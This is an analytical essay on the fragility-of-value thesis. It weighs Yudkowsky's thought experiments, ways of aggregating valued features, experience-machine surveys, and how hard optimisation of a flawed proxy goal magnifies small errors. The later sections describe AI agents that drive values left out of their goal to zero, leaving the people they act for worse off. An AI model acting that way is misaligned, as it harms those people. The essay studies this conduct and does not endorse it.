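# Is Value Fragile? The Strong Thesis, and How Much Wilderness People Would Keep in a Future That Goes Well for Them

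## What the fragility thesis says, and its strong and weak forms

The fragility of value is the thesis in ethics that a future could have almost everything humans care about, lack a single thing, and be worth almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the thesis its best-known statement in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. Whoever comes to direct the long-term future, whether people, institutions or machines, will act on some picture of what is good, and if Yudkowsky is right, a small flaw in that picture could destroy nearly all of the future's value. If he is wrong, it becomes worth asking how much error is tolerable.

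Yudkowsky argues for the thesis with three imaginary minds, each of which has almost all human values and the power to act on them. One lacks only boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It settles on a single excellent experience and replays it forever, throughout all the space it can reach.

Another mind wants the feelings that people most enjoy but does not care whether they match anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things.

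The last mind values everything humans value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. But he thinks a universe without a witness "might as well not be".

None of this requires the future to resemble the present. The good future Yudkowsky pictures is a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures no human alive today could share. He objects to the three minds because what they make is dull. He argues for rather little of this in the piece itself. He estimates that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his posts for the blog Overcoming Bias, and he assumes readers know them. The cases illustrate his conclusion, and people disagree about whether they are convincing.

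The claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky writes that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. He therefore needs at least two features of human values such that losing either would leave the future without value. The claim can still be true if humanity could lose some other feature, such as a taste for spicy food, without much harm. His boredom example, even if accepted, doesn't show what small mistakes in general would do.

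Retellings tend to drop this limit. *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular introduction on the website Intelligence Explosion, warns that leaving out even something that seems trivial can end in disaster. *SEQ RERUN Value is Fragile*, a forum post briefly summarizing the essay, changes Yudkowsky's "more than one" to "a lot of things".

### The companion claim about inheritance

Yudkowsky opens the essay with a different claim that is easy to confuse with the fragility thesis. He says that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shapes it. Metamorals are the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. This claim is about what produces a good future, while the fragility thesis is about how much a good future can lose before it stops being good.

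Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. If losing boredom or consciousness would ruin everything, but alien species often evolve both on their own, then value would be fragile even though a good future would need no inheritance from humans. Yudkowsky allows for something like this in another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, where he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities and adds that people might want to befriend an alien species that had independently evolved just these few. On the other hand, if a future with half of what humans care about would be about half as good, but hardly any non-human mind would care about any of it, then a good future would depend on inheritance from humans even though value would not be fragile.

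Yudkowsky doubts that other minds would share human boredom, and his reason depends on the distinction between instrumental and terminal value. Something has instrumental value to a mind that wants it as a means to something else, and terminal value to a mind that wants it for its own sake. Novelty can have either kind of value. A mind might try new things only because one of them could turn out better than what it has. Yudkowsky expects most goal-directed minds to explore only for as long as exploring is useful, then return to the best option they found, over and over. Humans keep wanting some novelty even when it leads to nothing better, which he attributes to an accident of evolution.

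Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the point to curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a mind can seek information it needs without delighting in finding it. The value missing from the mind in all three of the 2009 cases is a terminal one.

Fragility also differs from complexity. According to the reference entry *Complexity of value*, the complexity thesis is that what is good has no simple core and depends on a large number of independent parts. If a thousand separate goods each contributed a thousandth of the total, value would be very complex but not fragile, because losing any one good would barely reduce the total. Value could also be simple but fragile. If it were happiness multiplied by variety, for example, removing either factor would leave no value at all.

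### How to put a number on a future

Claiming that a future has lost nearly all its value requires a way to measure value. A value function assigns each possible future a number for how good it is. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought derive these numbers from comparisons between prospects, which are sets of possible futures with a probability attached to each. They consider moral views that can rank any two prospects and do so consistently. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison must not reverse it. And for any outcome, however good or bad, some shift in the probabilities must be able to offset it.

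Given these conditions, a standard theorem of decision theory supplies a value function on which the better prospect always has the higher average. The theorem leaves open where zero lies and how large a unit is, much as the makers of thermometers had to choose both. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the zero point at extinction, meaning that the human population falls to nothing and no successor of moral worth takes its place. They set 1 at a best feasible future, one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. In symbols, a future F has value p when

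F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction.

A future worth 0.3 is thus as good as a 30 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Futures worth at least 0.5 count as mostly-great. Futures with so much misery that extinction would be better are worth less than 0.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that anyone who puts most wonderful-sounding futures below the halfway mark on this scale should be willing to trade a guaranteed future of that kind for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would refuse, which on this scale means that they rate the guaranteed future higher than they may have said. The scale also doesn't fit every moral view, because on some views certain pairs of futures have no ranking.

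### Two meanings of "worthless" and three of "small loss"

A future worth 0.00001 on the scale need not be worthless, even though that number is very close to zero. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse says that a future with a tiny fraction of the value of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow. He says its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

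A modest but good future, such as a thousand more happy years for ten billion people on Earth, provides a third point of comparison that clears this up. If a best feasible future is worth 1 and is a million times better than the modest one, the modest one is worth 0.000001. A flawed future worth 0.00001 would then be ten times as good as the modest one, so losing it would clearly matter. A flawed future worth 0.000000001 would have a thousandth of the modest one's value, which is close to nothing by any ordinary standard.

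A future is near the zero point, then, when it is hardly better than extinction, even compared with modest goods. A future can also be worth a small fraction of the best feasible one just because the best is so enormous. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky clearly means that a future that fails to inherit human values would be near the zero point, since he describes it as "Something whose loss you wouldn't mourn". *In Praise of Boredom* makes a milder claim, that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness would mean losing "most of the expected value of the Future". Expected value is an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. This claim is milder because a future could lose most of a vast amount of value and still have plenty left.

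"Small loss" is equally ambiguous. A feature may be missing, as boredom is from the mind that replays one experience. It may be reduced, so that the mind still dislikes repetition, but less than humans do, and the future has somewhat less variety than it should. Or the goal may misdescribe the feature. For example, a mind might care about variety but count two experiences as different whenever any detail differs. It could then play the same symphony forever, changing one note each time, and score perfectly. Such a goal is a proxy, meaning that it resembles the true value function but differs from it somewhere.

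Yudkowsky's three cases all involve a missing feature, yet people often quote them to support claims about the other kinds of loss. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports the researcher Katja Grace's observation that the cases are very specific ways of being slightly different. Carlsmith also quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky goes further and makes a claim about misdescription. Yudkowsky says that if someone has an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value of what an AI builds from the mutated version "falls off rapidly". This claim is much broader, since a thousand bytes can mutate in a great many ways, but it doesn't specify how far the value falls.

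MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) has a slogan with the same ambiguity. It says that a goal system that is 90 per cent right does not deliver 90 per cent of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to him. "90 per cent right" might mean that one feature in ten is missing, that every feature is at nine-tenths strength, or that the description contains scattered errors. Taken literally, the slogan would be true even if such a goal system delivered 60 per cent of the value. Only the phone number analogy, in which dialling one wrong digit reaches a stranger, suggests that all the value would be lost.

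Combining each kind of loss with each meaning of "worthless" gives six claims. The claims that the future's value would be near the zero point are versions of the strong fragility thesis, and the claims that it would merely be well short of the best are versions of the weak fragility thesis.

| The small loss | The future ends up near the zero point | The future ends up at a small fraction of the best, perhaps still very good |
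|---|---|---|
| A feature is missing | Strong: without boredom, one experience repeats for ever | Weak: billions of people live happily, but nobody makes great art |
| A feature is somewhat reduced | Strong: slightly less variety makes everything else pointless | Weak: slightly less variety costs most of the value, and people still flourish |
| The goal slightly misdescribes a feature | Strong: a mind pursues a near-copy of happiness, and nobody is happy | Weak: a mind gives pleasure too much weight against friendship, and lives are pleasant but shallow |

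These claims differ greatly in plausibility. The strong claim about a merely reduced feature is the hardest to believe, and nothing in the three cases supports it. The strong claims imply the weak ones, since a future near the zero point is well short of the best, but the weak claims don't imply the strong ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill, for instance, argue that one flaw can remove most of a future's attainable value, while granting that many futures which fall short in this way would be wonderful in absolute terms. Their arguments support the weak thesis, but a defender of the strong thesis needs further argument. A loss that left the future mostly-great would support neither thesis.

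### Fragility and convergence

The numbers also depend on whose values set the scale. People's current opinions are a poor standard, because people are sometimes ignorant or confused about what they care about. Writers on fragility therefore tend to use reflective values, meaning what a person would value after learning more and thinking longer.

That appeal raises a second question, about convergence, which Carlsmith separates from fragility. The fragility question is how good the future would be by one agent's reflective values if another agent, whose reflective values differ slightly, shaped it with great intensity. The convergence question is whether two agents whose present desires and convictions differ slightly would arrive at the same reflective values.

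Two sisters might disagree about how much variety a good life needs. If long reflection would bring them to the same answer, neither has reason to fear the future the other would build after reflecting, however fragile value is. But reflection might instead leave them with a small, permanent disagreement. Each would then find the other's ideal future nearly as good as her own if value is sturdy, but close to worthless if value is fragile in the strong sense.

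Evidence that people would come to agree therefore doesn't count against the strong thesis, although it would make the thesis much less alarming in practice. Carlsmith warns against assuming such agreement even among humans, calling it a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Wilderness is a good test of the fragility thesis because many people value it and it takes up land, and in time perhaps planets and stars, that could be used for other things. Moral views disagree about whether it is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a permanent nature preserve. But on views that rank a planet of flourishing lives above a barren one, such a preserve could lose most of the value that could have been achieved.

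## How valued features combine, and whether losing one removes all worth

Whether losing one feature removes all of a future's value depends on how the features combine. Suppose people care about five features of a future: happiness, freedom, variety, friendship and knowledge. Each has a score from 0 (absent) to 1 (full strength), and the future's value, V, is some function of the five scores. With some functions, losing one feature lowers V modestly, and with others it reduces V to zero.

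### Sums, products and minimums

The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is a feature's score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Losing a feature costs its own weight and nothing more. A product,

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅,

treats the features as complementary, meaning that each adds little or nothing unless the others are present. A single zero makes the whole product zero. The same is true of a minimum,

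V = min(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅),

which makes a future exactly as good as its weakest feature.

With all five features at full strength, V is 1 under each rule. If one feature disappears, the sum, which is the average when weights are equal, drops to 0.8, and the product and the minimum drop to 0. If that feature instead weakens by a tenth, the average is 0.98, and the product and the minimum are both 0.9.

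These rules are close relatives. Economists have a formula for how well one input to production can replace another, and it covers the whole range:

V = (Σ wᵢxᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ sets how easily one feature makes up for another. At ρ = 1 the formula is the weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the product of the scores each raised to the power of its weight, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. If one feature goes to zero, V goes to zero for every ρ at or below 0. For a positive ρ some value remains, though perhaps not much. With five equal features, losing one leaves 0.8^(1/ρ) of the value, which is 0.64 at ρ = 0.5 but only 0.11 at ρ = 0.1.

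| Rule (five equal features, four at full strength) | Fifth at 0.9 | Fifth at 0.5 | Fifth at 0.01 | Fifth at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (ρ = 1) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Geometric mean (ρ near 0) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ρ = −1 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Minimum (ρ towards −∞) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Plain product | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |

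The plain product is the geometric mean raised to the fifth power, so the two rank futures in the same order and differ only over gambles. Under the plain product, a future with friendship at half strength is exactly as good as a coin toss between the full future and extinction. Under the geometric mean, the gamble would need an 87 per cent chance of the full future to be as good. Few people would probably take the coin toss, which suggests that if features do multiply, weakening one removes less value than the plain product implies.

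Even the plain product supports the strong fragility thesis only when a feature is missing or nearly missing. If a modest but good future is worth a millionth of the best feasible one, weakening one feature lowers the product to that level only if the feature falls to a millionth of its full strength. A mind that disliked repetition slightly less than humans do would still create a future with far more variety than that. Strong optimisation for a goal that neglects a feature might reduce it that much, but the formula alone doesn't imply that it would. The feature also has to be missing nearly everywhere. If freedom is essential to each life and the values of lives add up, a future in which a tenth of the people lack freedom keeps about nine-tenths of its value.

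Small losses can still accumulate. Five features at 0.9 give a product of 0.59, and a hundred give about 0.00003. Someone who thinks that value has hundreds of parts, all of them essential, could therefore reach the strong thesis through many slight shortfalls. But Yudkowsky allows that value would survive some losses, so a mixed formula fits his view better:

V = c × r × n × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

Here c, r and n are scores for consciousness, contact with reality and novelty, and the sum in brackets covers everything less important, such as spicy food. Losing spicy food lowers the sum only by its weight, but losing c, r or n reduces the total value to zero. People disagree about which features, if any, belong outside the brackets.

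### A model with five random factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that one flaw could undo much of the appeal of an otherwise wonderful future. They suggest that a civilisation of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a wide variety of happy drones engineered for their role. They explain this with a toy model that multiplies several independent factors to get a future's value, where each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

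With one factor, the average future is worth 0.5. Each further factor halves the average, so with five it is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. The future at the 99.9th centile, which stands in for the best feasible one, is worth about 0.48. The future at the 75th centile is better than three-quarters of the others but is worth only 0.034, about 7 per cent of the value of the best. The median future is worth less than 0.01, and fewer than 2 per cent of futures reach half the value of the best.

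These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the factors are independent and drawn uniformly. Independence means that a civilisation that gets one factor right is no more likely to get the others right. If the factors were instead perfectly correlated, perhaps because a wise civilisation is wise about everything, the average would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, and 13 per cent of futures would reach at least half the value of the best. Drawing the factors uniformly makes a civilisation as likely to achieve almost none of a factor as almost all of it. If every factor were instead drawn from between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth 0.59 and the worst possible one 0.33.

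The result also depends on multiplying the factors. If the five uniform factors were averaged instead, a typical future would be worth 0.5 and the one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.87, so the typical future would be mostly-great.

The model shows only what would follow if value were a product of several factors, so the case for treating it as a product has to come from elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer two analogies. One is wealth, where people who do well on every contributing factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But wealth is useful as a means to other things, and how causes combine to produce it tells us little about how goods combine to make a future worthwhile.

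The other analogy is a person whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing might be much closer to that of a median life than to the best lives. That is plausible, but most people would say that a median life is well worth living, so the analogy supports the weak fragility thesis but not the strong one.

The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below 0. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this. Two negatives multiply to a positive, so a future that went badly wrong in two ways could be scored as good.

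### Wholes worth more than their parts

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers call a whole whose value differs from that sum an organic unity. Moore's example is a person's awareness of something beautiful, which has great value. The beautiful object has comparatively little value if nobody is aware of it, and people commonly think it has none. Consciousness alone can't account for the difference, because being conscious of something dull isn't worth much either.

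With made-up numbers, where b is beauty and c is consciousness, Moore's example might look like this:

V = b + c + 98bc.

Suppose beauty and consciousness together are worth 100, and either alone is worth 1. Removing one then destroys 99 per cent of the value. But Moore's principle doesn't determine how much value the combination adds. If it added only 2, the whole would be worth 4, and either part alone would keep a quarter of that. This whole would also be an organic unity, so organic unities can exist whether value is fragile or sturdy.

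Moore also distinguishes a part of something good from a means to it. If the laws of nature were different, people might get the same good without the means they now need, but they could never get it without one of its parts, because what remained would be a different thing. If consciousness is part of what makes a future good, then no technology could supply that good without consciousness.

Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The Additive Fallacy*, criticises a common method in ethics. Philosophers test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If one case seems worse, they conclude that the factor makes the same difference everywhere. Kagan objects that this follows only if the factors' contributions are added together. A factor that multiplies the others can matter enormously in one case and not at all in another. Kagan was writing about what makes acts right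 or wrong, but his point also applies to Yudkowsky's cases, each of which removes one feature. Such a case shows at most what that feature contributes when all the others are present.

The same mistake can lead to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes how some hedonists ask whether knowledge, rational activity and awareness of beauty would be good for someone who got no enjoyment from them and had no desire for them to continue. They answer no, and conclude that the value must lie in the enjoyment. But this assumes that the whole is worth the sum of its parts. Parfit suggests that what is best for people may be a composite, such as gaining knowledge, loving and being loved, while strongly wanting these things. Either half alone might have "little or no value".

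This is much closer to the strong thesis than Moore's principle is, but Parfit offers it only as a view someone might hold, and declines to choose between the theories he discusses. The phrase "little or no" also covers two different possibilities. If half of the composite is worth nothing, the strong thesis is right about that case, but if half is worth a twentieth of the whole, a vast future could lack the other half and still be very good.

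Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends addition against such examples. He likes riding his bike and he likes listening to music, but not both at once. Addition can account for this if the list of his values includes being able to focus, which he also cares about. Whenever addition seems to fail, Schwarz expects to find that the list of basic values was incomplete or too coarse.

This defence doesn't make value any less fragile. If the basic item is joyful discovery, rather than joy and discovery separately, a joyless discovery can be worth nothing even if values add up. Schwarz accepts that his hypothesis is compatible with any ranking of complete outcomes. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Campbell Brown (2020) considers the related worry that additivity may not matter if one can always assign values to the parts so that they add up to the right totals. Brown argues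 that whether it matters depends on what counts as a part of what.

An opponent of the strong thesis therefore needs the more substantial claim that features such as joy and discovery keep some worth on their own. A replayed moment of bliss is still bliss whenever someone feels it, and a discovery that nobody enjoys is still a piece of understanding. On this reply, the three futures seem worthless because readers compare them with the magnificent futures they might have been. Since the zero point is extinction, it is fairer to compare them with nothing. Someone who prefers a universe of endless bliss of one kind to nothing has given up the claim that such a future is worth zero. It is harder to say how much each of the three futures is worth, and the answer differs between them.

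### A future without consciousness

Of the features people value, consciousness is the one most plausibly necessary for anything to have value. Hedonism requires it, because pleasure is an experience. Parfit's composite view does too, because enjoyment is half of the composite. Even Moore, who thought unseen beauty might have some value, thought it had little.

Some views conflict with this. Parfit discusses theories on which a person's life can go better or worse because of events they never learn about, as when an exile's children fail in life because of how he brought them up. On such a theory, there might be some value in an unconscious mind getting what it wants, if such a mind can want things in the relevant sense. People who think a forest or a canyon has worth with nobody there to see it would also object.

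However, even if consciousness is only one of the things people value, a world without it would lose most of the others too. Happiness, affection and the enjoyment of beauty all need somebody to feel them. If four out of five equally weighted features depend on consciousness, losing it lowers their total value from 1 to 0.2, even when the features are added rather than multiplied. If all five depend on it, the total falls to 0.

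The case therefore strongly supports the strong thesis for one feature, but it provides little evidence about the others or about partial losses. If one mind in ten lacked experience, the other nine could still be living good lives.

### A future without contact with reality

Yudkowsky calls the mind whose feelings match nothing real its own "experience machine". The phrase comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a device that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. If they would refuse, they seem to care about more than how life feels from the inside.

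Hedonists think the mind in this case has lost nothing. Objective-list theorists, who hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them, think it has lost a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on an objective-list theory, a future full of blissful "happiness machines" might lose almost everything of value. They add that if only experience matters, a civilisation of real friendship and achievement might waste resources that could have supported such machines.

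Most people refuse Nozick's offer. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that 77 per cent of the 1,642 philosophers who answered in 2020 would not enter the machine and 13 per cent would. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of participants refused, and Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71 per cent did. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is less strange than the machine and also leaves people's perception of the world intact, so it isn't clear which difference caused the rise.

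Many people who refuse the machine do so for reasons that Nozick ruled out. About a third of the refusers in Weijers's study ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study by Guido Löhr that found such lapses in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, against 39 per cent of the laypeople.

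People may also prefer whatever they already have. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe de Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could leave. 87 per cent preferred to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco. He concluded that refusing Nozick's offer is not evidence that people value contact with reality. De Brigard (2025) returns to the argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

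Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Of 82 people, 54.5 per cent said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the machine in this version also offers far more pleasure. Someone could value reality and still think the extra pleasure matters more.

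Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. The complaint is fair, but Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

On the whole, the studies fit a sum of valued features better than a product. If contact with reality multiplied everything else, life in the machine would be worth nothing however pleasant it was, so no extra pleasure could make it better than a decent real life. But about half of the participants chose the machine for Boris when it was more pleasant, and about half preferred it to Monaco. Rowland suggests that many people think reality is good in itself but counts for less than pleasure.

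A weighted sum can express that view. Suppose pleasure has a weight of 0.7 and reality 0.3. A machine life with full pleasure is then worth 0.7, and a real life with half as much pleasure is worth 0.65, so Boris should plug in. If both lives have full pleasure, the real one is worth 0.3 more.

These surveys asked what would be best for one person while the rest of the world carried on. In Yudkowsky's case there may be nobody outside the machine, and so no real friends for anyone. Someone could choose the machine for Boris and still mourn a universe without real relationships. But a hedonist would not mourn this, and on the weights above the future would keep most of its value. Its value would fall near zero only on a view like Parfit's composite, in a version where joy over things that never happened is worth almost nothing.

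### A future without variety

The mind without boredom repeats one superb experience, and the value of its future depends on whether a second identical experience adds any value to the first.

Let one such experience be worth v, and let the mind have it N times. If every repeat counts in full, the total is N × v, which could be enormous, and the future loses only the value that variety would have added. If repeats add nothing, the total is v, however many galaxies the mind fills. A single excellent experience is surely worth less than a thousand happy years for ten billion people, so the future would be near the zero point, as the strong thesis claims.

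Repeats might also lose their value gradually. If each is worth 99 per cent of the one before, the total can never exceed 100v. Even if the decline slows down, so that the second experience is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much and so on, a hundred billion billion of them add up to only about 47v. But if every repeat keeps a tenth of the original value, the total keeps growing, and the future retains about a tenth of the value it would have had if repeats counted in full. The strong thesis about boredom therefore requires that repeats be worth nothing, or fade towards nothing.

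Pain gives us a reason to doubt that repeating a good experience makes it worthless. If someone goes through an hour of agony and then, with no memory of it, goes through exactly the same hour again, the second hour seems just as bad as the first. It would be odd, then, if a second identical hour of joy were worth nothing. A defender of the strong thesis could reply that variety matters for good experiences and not for bad ones, but they would need to explain why.

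Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes a similar dispute about single lives. Roderick Chisholm and Noah Lemos hold that a life of suitably different days is better than one that repeats the same day, even if each day is equally good on its own. Fred Feldman's work suggests that variety is good only because it prevents boredom. If so, a mind that cannot be bored loses nothing when its days repeat, and readers who recoil from its future may be imagining how bored they would be. Even if Chisholm and Lemos are right, it doesn't follow that the repeated days are worthless.

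Parfit gives a more direct argument against adding up repeated goods. He compares fifty wonderful years with an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If the value of the days simply added up, the endless life would eventually be worth more, but he doesn't believe it would be better. His example involves only small pleasures, though, whereas the mind without boredom repeats one of the best possible experiences. Someone could agree with Parfit about the endless life and still think that repeating such an experience is worth something.

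It may also matter who has the experiences. A single mind that replays the same hour for ever seems much worse off than a trillion people in distant galaxies who each live the same excellent life once, unaware of one another, even though the two universes are equally repetitive. Moorhouse and MacAskill count a future of identical, highly optimised lives as a possible moral catastrophe, because it could lose almost all its value if diversity matters. Anyone who thinks a life matters for the sake of the person living it will find that hard to accept, since the trillionth person has as much to lose as the first.

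## How strong optimisation enlarges a small error in the goal

If the value of a future is the product of its valued features, losing one feature ruins the future, but weakening one usually leaves most of the value. So a slightly wrong goal produces a worthless future only if something turns a slight shortfall in a feature into a nearly total one. Defenders of the strong fragility thesis think a powerful mind would do this simply by being very good at pursuing its goal.

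Let u be the true value function and u′ a proxy for it. Suppose an agent chooses the available outcome that scores highest on u′. How much of the attainable u does that outcome achieve? The worry is specifically about extreme optimisation, where the agent arranges nearly all available resources to score as high as possible on u′.

### Two goods and one budget

Suppose an agent divides one unit of resources between two goods, say pleasure and discovery, in amounts a and b. The true value of the result is √(ab), so an even split is best, and a future that lacks either good is worth nothing. The agent instead maximises a proxy, a<sup>p</sup>b<sup>q</sup>, in which the weights p and q are wrong. It does this by dividing the resources in proportion to those weights.

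| Weights in the proxy (pleasure : discovery) | Share of resources going to discovery | Share of attainable value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 60 : 40 | 40% | 98% |
| 90 : 10 | 10% | 60% |
| 99 : 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 99.9 : 0.1 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 100 : 0 | none | 0% |

The agent optimises as hard as it can in every row, yet in most rows a good deal of value survives. Even when the proxy weights pleasure 99 times as heavily as discovery, a fifth of the attainable value remains. To bring the future down to a millionth of the best, the proxy would have to give discovery only about one part in four trillion of the weight. Leaving discovery out altogether causes a loss that large, but no ordinary misjudgement of its importance would.

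A proxy with the wrong functional form is more dangerous. Suppose the agent adds the goods instead of multiplying them, and maximises 0.51a + 0.49b. A unit of resources then scores slightly higher when spent on pleasure than on discovery, so the agent spends everything on pleasure, as it would if it ignored discovery altogether, and the true value is zero.

In familiar cases, this proxy looks nearly right. If both scores are doubled, so that an even split gets 1 on each, they differ by less than 0.03 for every split between 40:60 and 60:40. An agent limited to those splits would choose 60:40 and keep 98 per cent of the value, but if it could choose any split, it would keep none.

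### Small displacements from the best outcome

The 60:40 split costs so little for the same reason that a small step from the top of a rounded hill loses hardly any height. Let d be the displacement, a list of the ways in which the chosen outcome differs from the best one. The loss is then roughly

½dᵀHd,

where H is a table of numbers for how sharply value curves downwards in each direction. If outcomes can differ in only one way, this is just ½Hd², so halving the displacement cuts the loss to a quarter.

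In the example, H is 4 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. A 60:40 split has a displacement of 0.1, and the formula gives a loss of 0.02, which matches the table. At 90:10 the formula gives 0.32, but the actual loss is 0.40. When all the resources go to pleasure, the formula gives 0.5, but the actual loss is 1 because no value remains. The formula is accurate only near the best outcome, and in this example it increasingly understates the loss further away.

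The loss depends as much on the direction of the displacement as on its distance. Suppose H is 20 for how much freedom people have and 0.002 for the style of their buildings. A displacement of 0.1 then removes a tenth of the value if it affects freedom, and a hundred-thousandth if it affects building style. An agent with a flawed goal therefore does little harm if it can change only the buildings.

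### Features left out of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about goals that omit some of what a person values. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot acts for this person, but its goal includes only some of the attributes. All the attributes, including the omitted ones, draw on the same limited resources, and none can fall below its own minimum.

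If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at the lowest possible level. Suppose a missing attribute were still above that level. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in its goal, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This holds however much the person cares about the missing attribute and however little the robot gains by sacrificing it.

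Optimising any incomplete goal can do unlimited damage if a further condition holds, which is that the possible states reaching a given level of value always form a bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Optimisation then eventually takes the person below any given level of value, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. The condition holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, each uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the extra value each brings per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as it grows.

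If the value of a future is the sum of its scores on separate features, leaving one feature out of the goal does limited harm only if that feature's score cannot go below zero. Knowledge seems to meet this condition, since a world can't have less than none of it, so leaving it out would lose only the value it would have added. But a mind whose goal ignored pain might cause any amount of it, which could make the future worse than extinction.

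An example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows how much the outcome depends on the floor. A company recommends content to users and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of the scores on these four, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. If the system's goal covers only two of the four, whichever two they are, true value rises for a while and then falls below where it started.

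Under these formulas, the system ends with about 7.07 on each attribute in its goal and 0 on the others, for a total of about 14.1. The ideal is 5 on each of the four attributes, for a total of 20, so the system reaches about 71 per cent of the ideal. That would be mostly-great by the standard for whole futures, but it would be worth nothing if value were the product of the four scores rather than their sum.

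Unlike the product formula alone, the model gives a reason to expect a neglected feature to fall to its floor. Whether that fall destroys everything still depends on how the features combine and how low the floor is. The model also assumes that every attribute competes with every other for resources. But a mind that explores to find better experiences would preserve some novelty without valuing it, at least until it had learned all it needed. The theorems also cover only goals that omit a feature, not goals that include every feature but get the weights somewhat wrong.

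### Selecting hard on an imperfect score

A goal can also contain scattered errors, overrating some outcomes and underrating others. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas (2023) asks how hard one should optimise for a flawed measurement. Each option has a true value V and a score V + X, where X is a random error. Optimising harder means accepting only options with higher scores.

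The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. Extreme values quickly become very rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as that of human height, but remain fairly common in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of wealth.

Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, and true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same bell curve, options with a score of 100 have an average true value of 50. If instead one error in ten thousand exceeds 100, nearly every option with such a score has an ordinary true value and a huge error, because only about one true value in a hundred billion trillion exceeds even 10.

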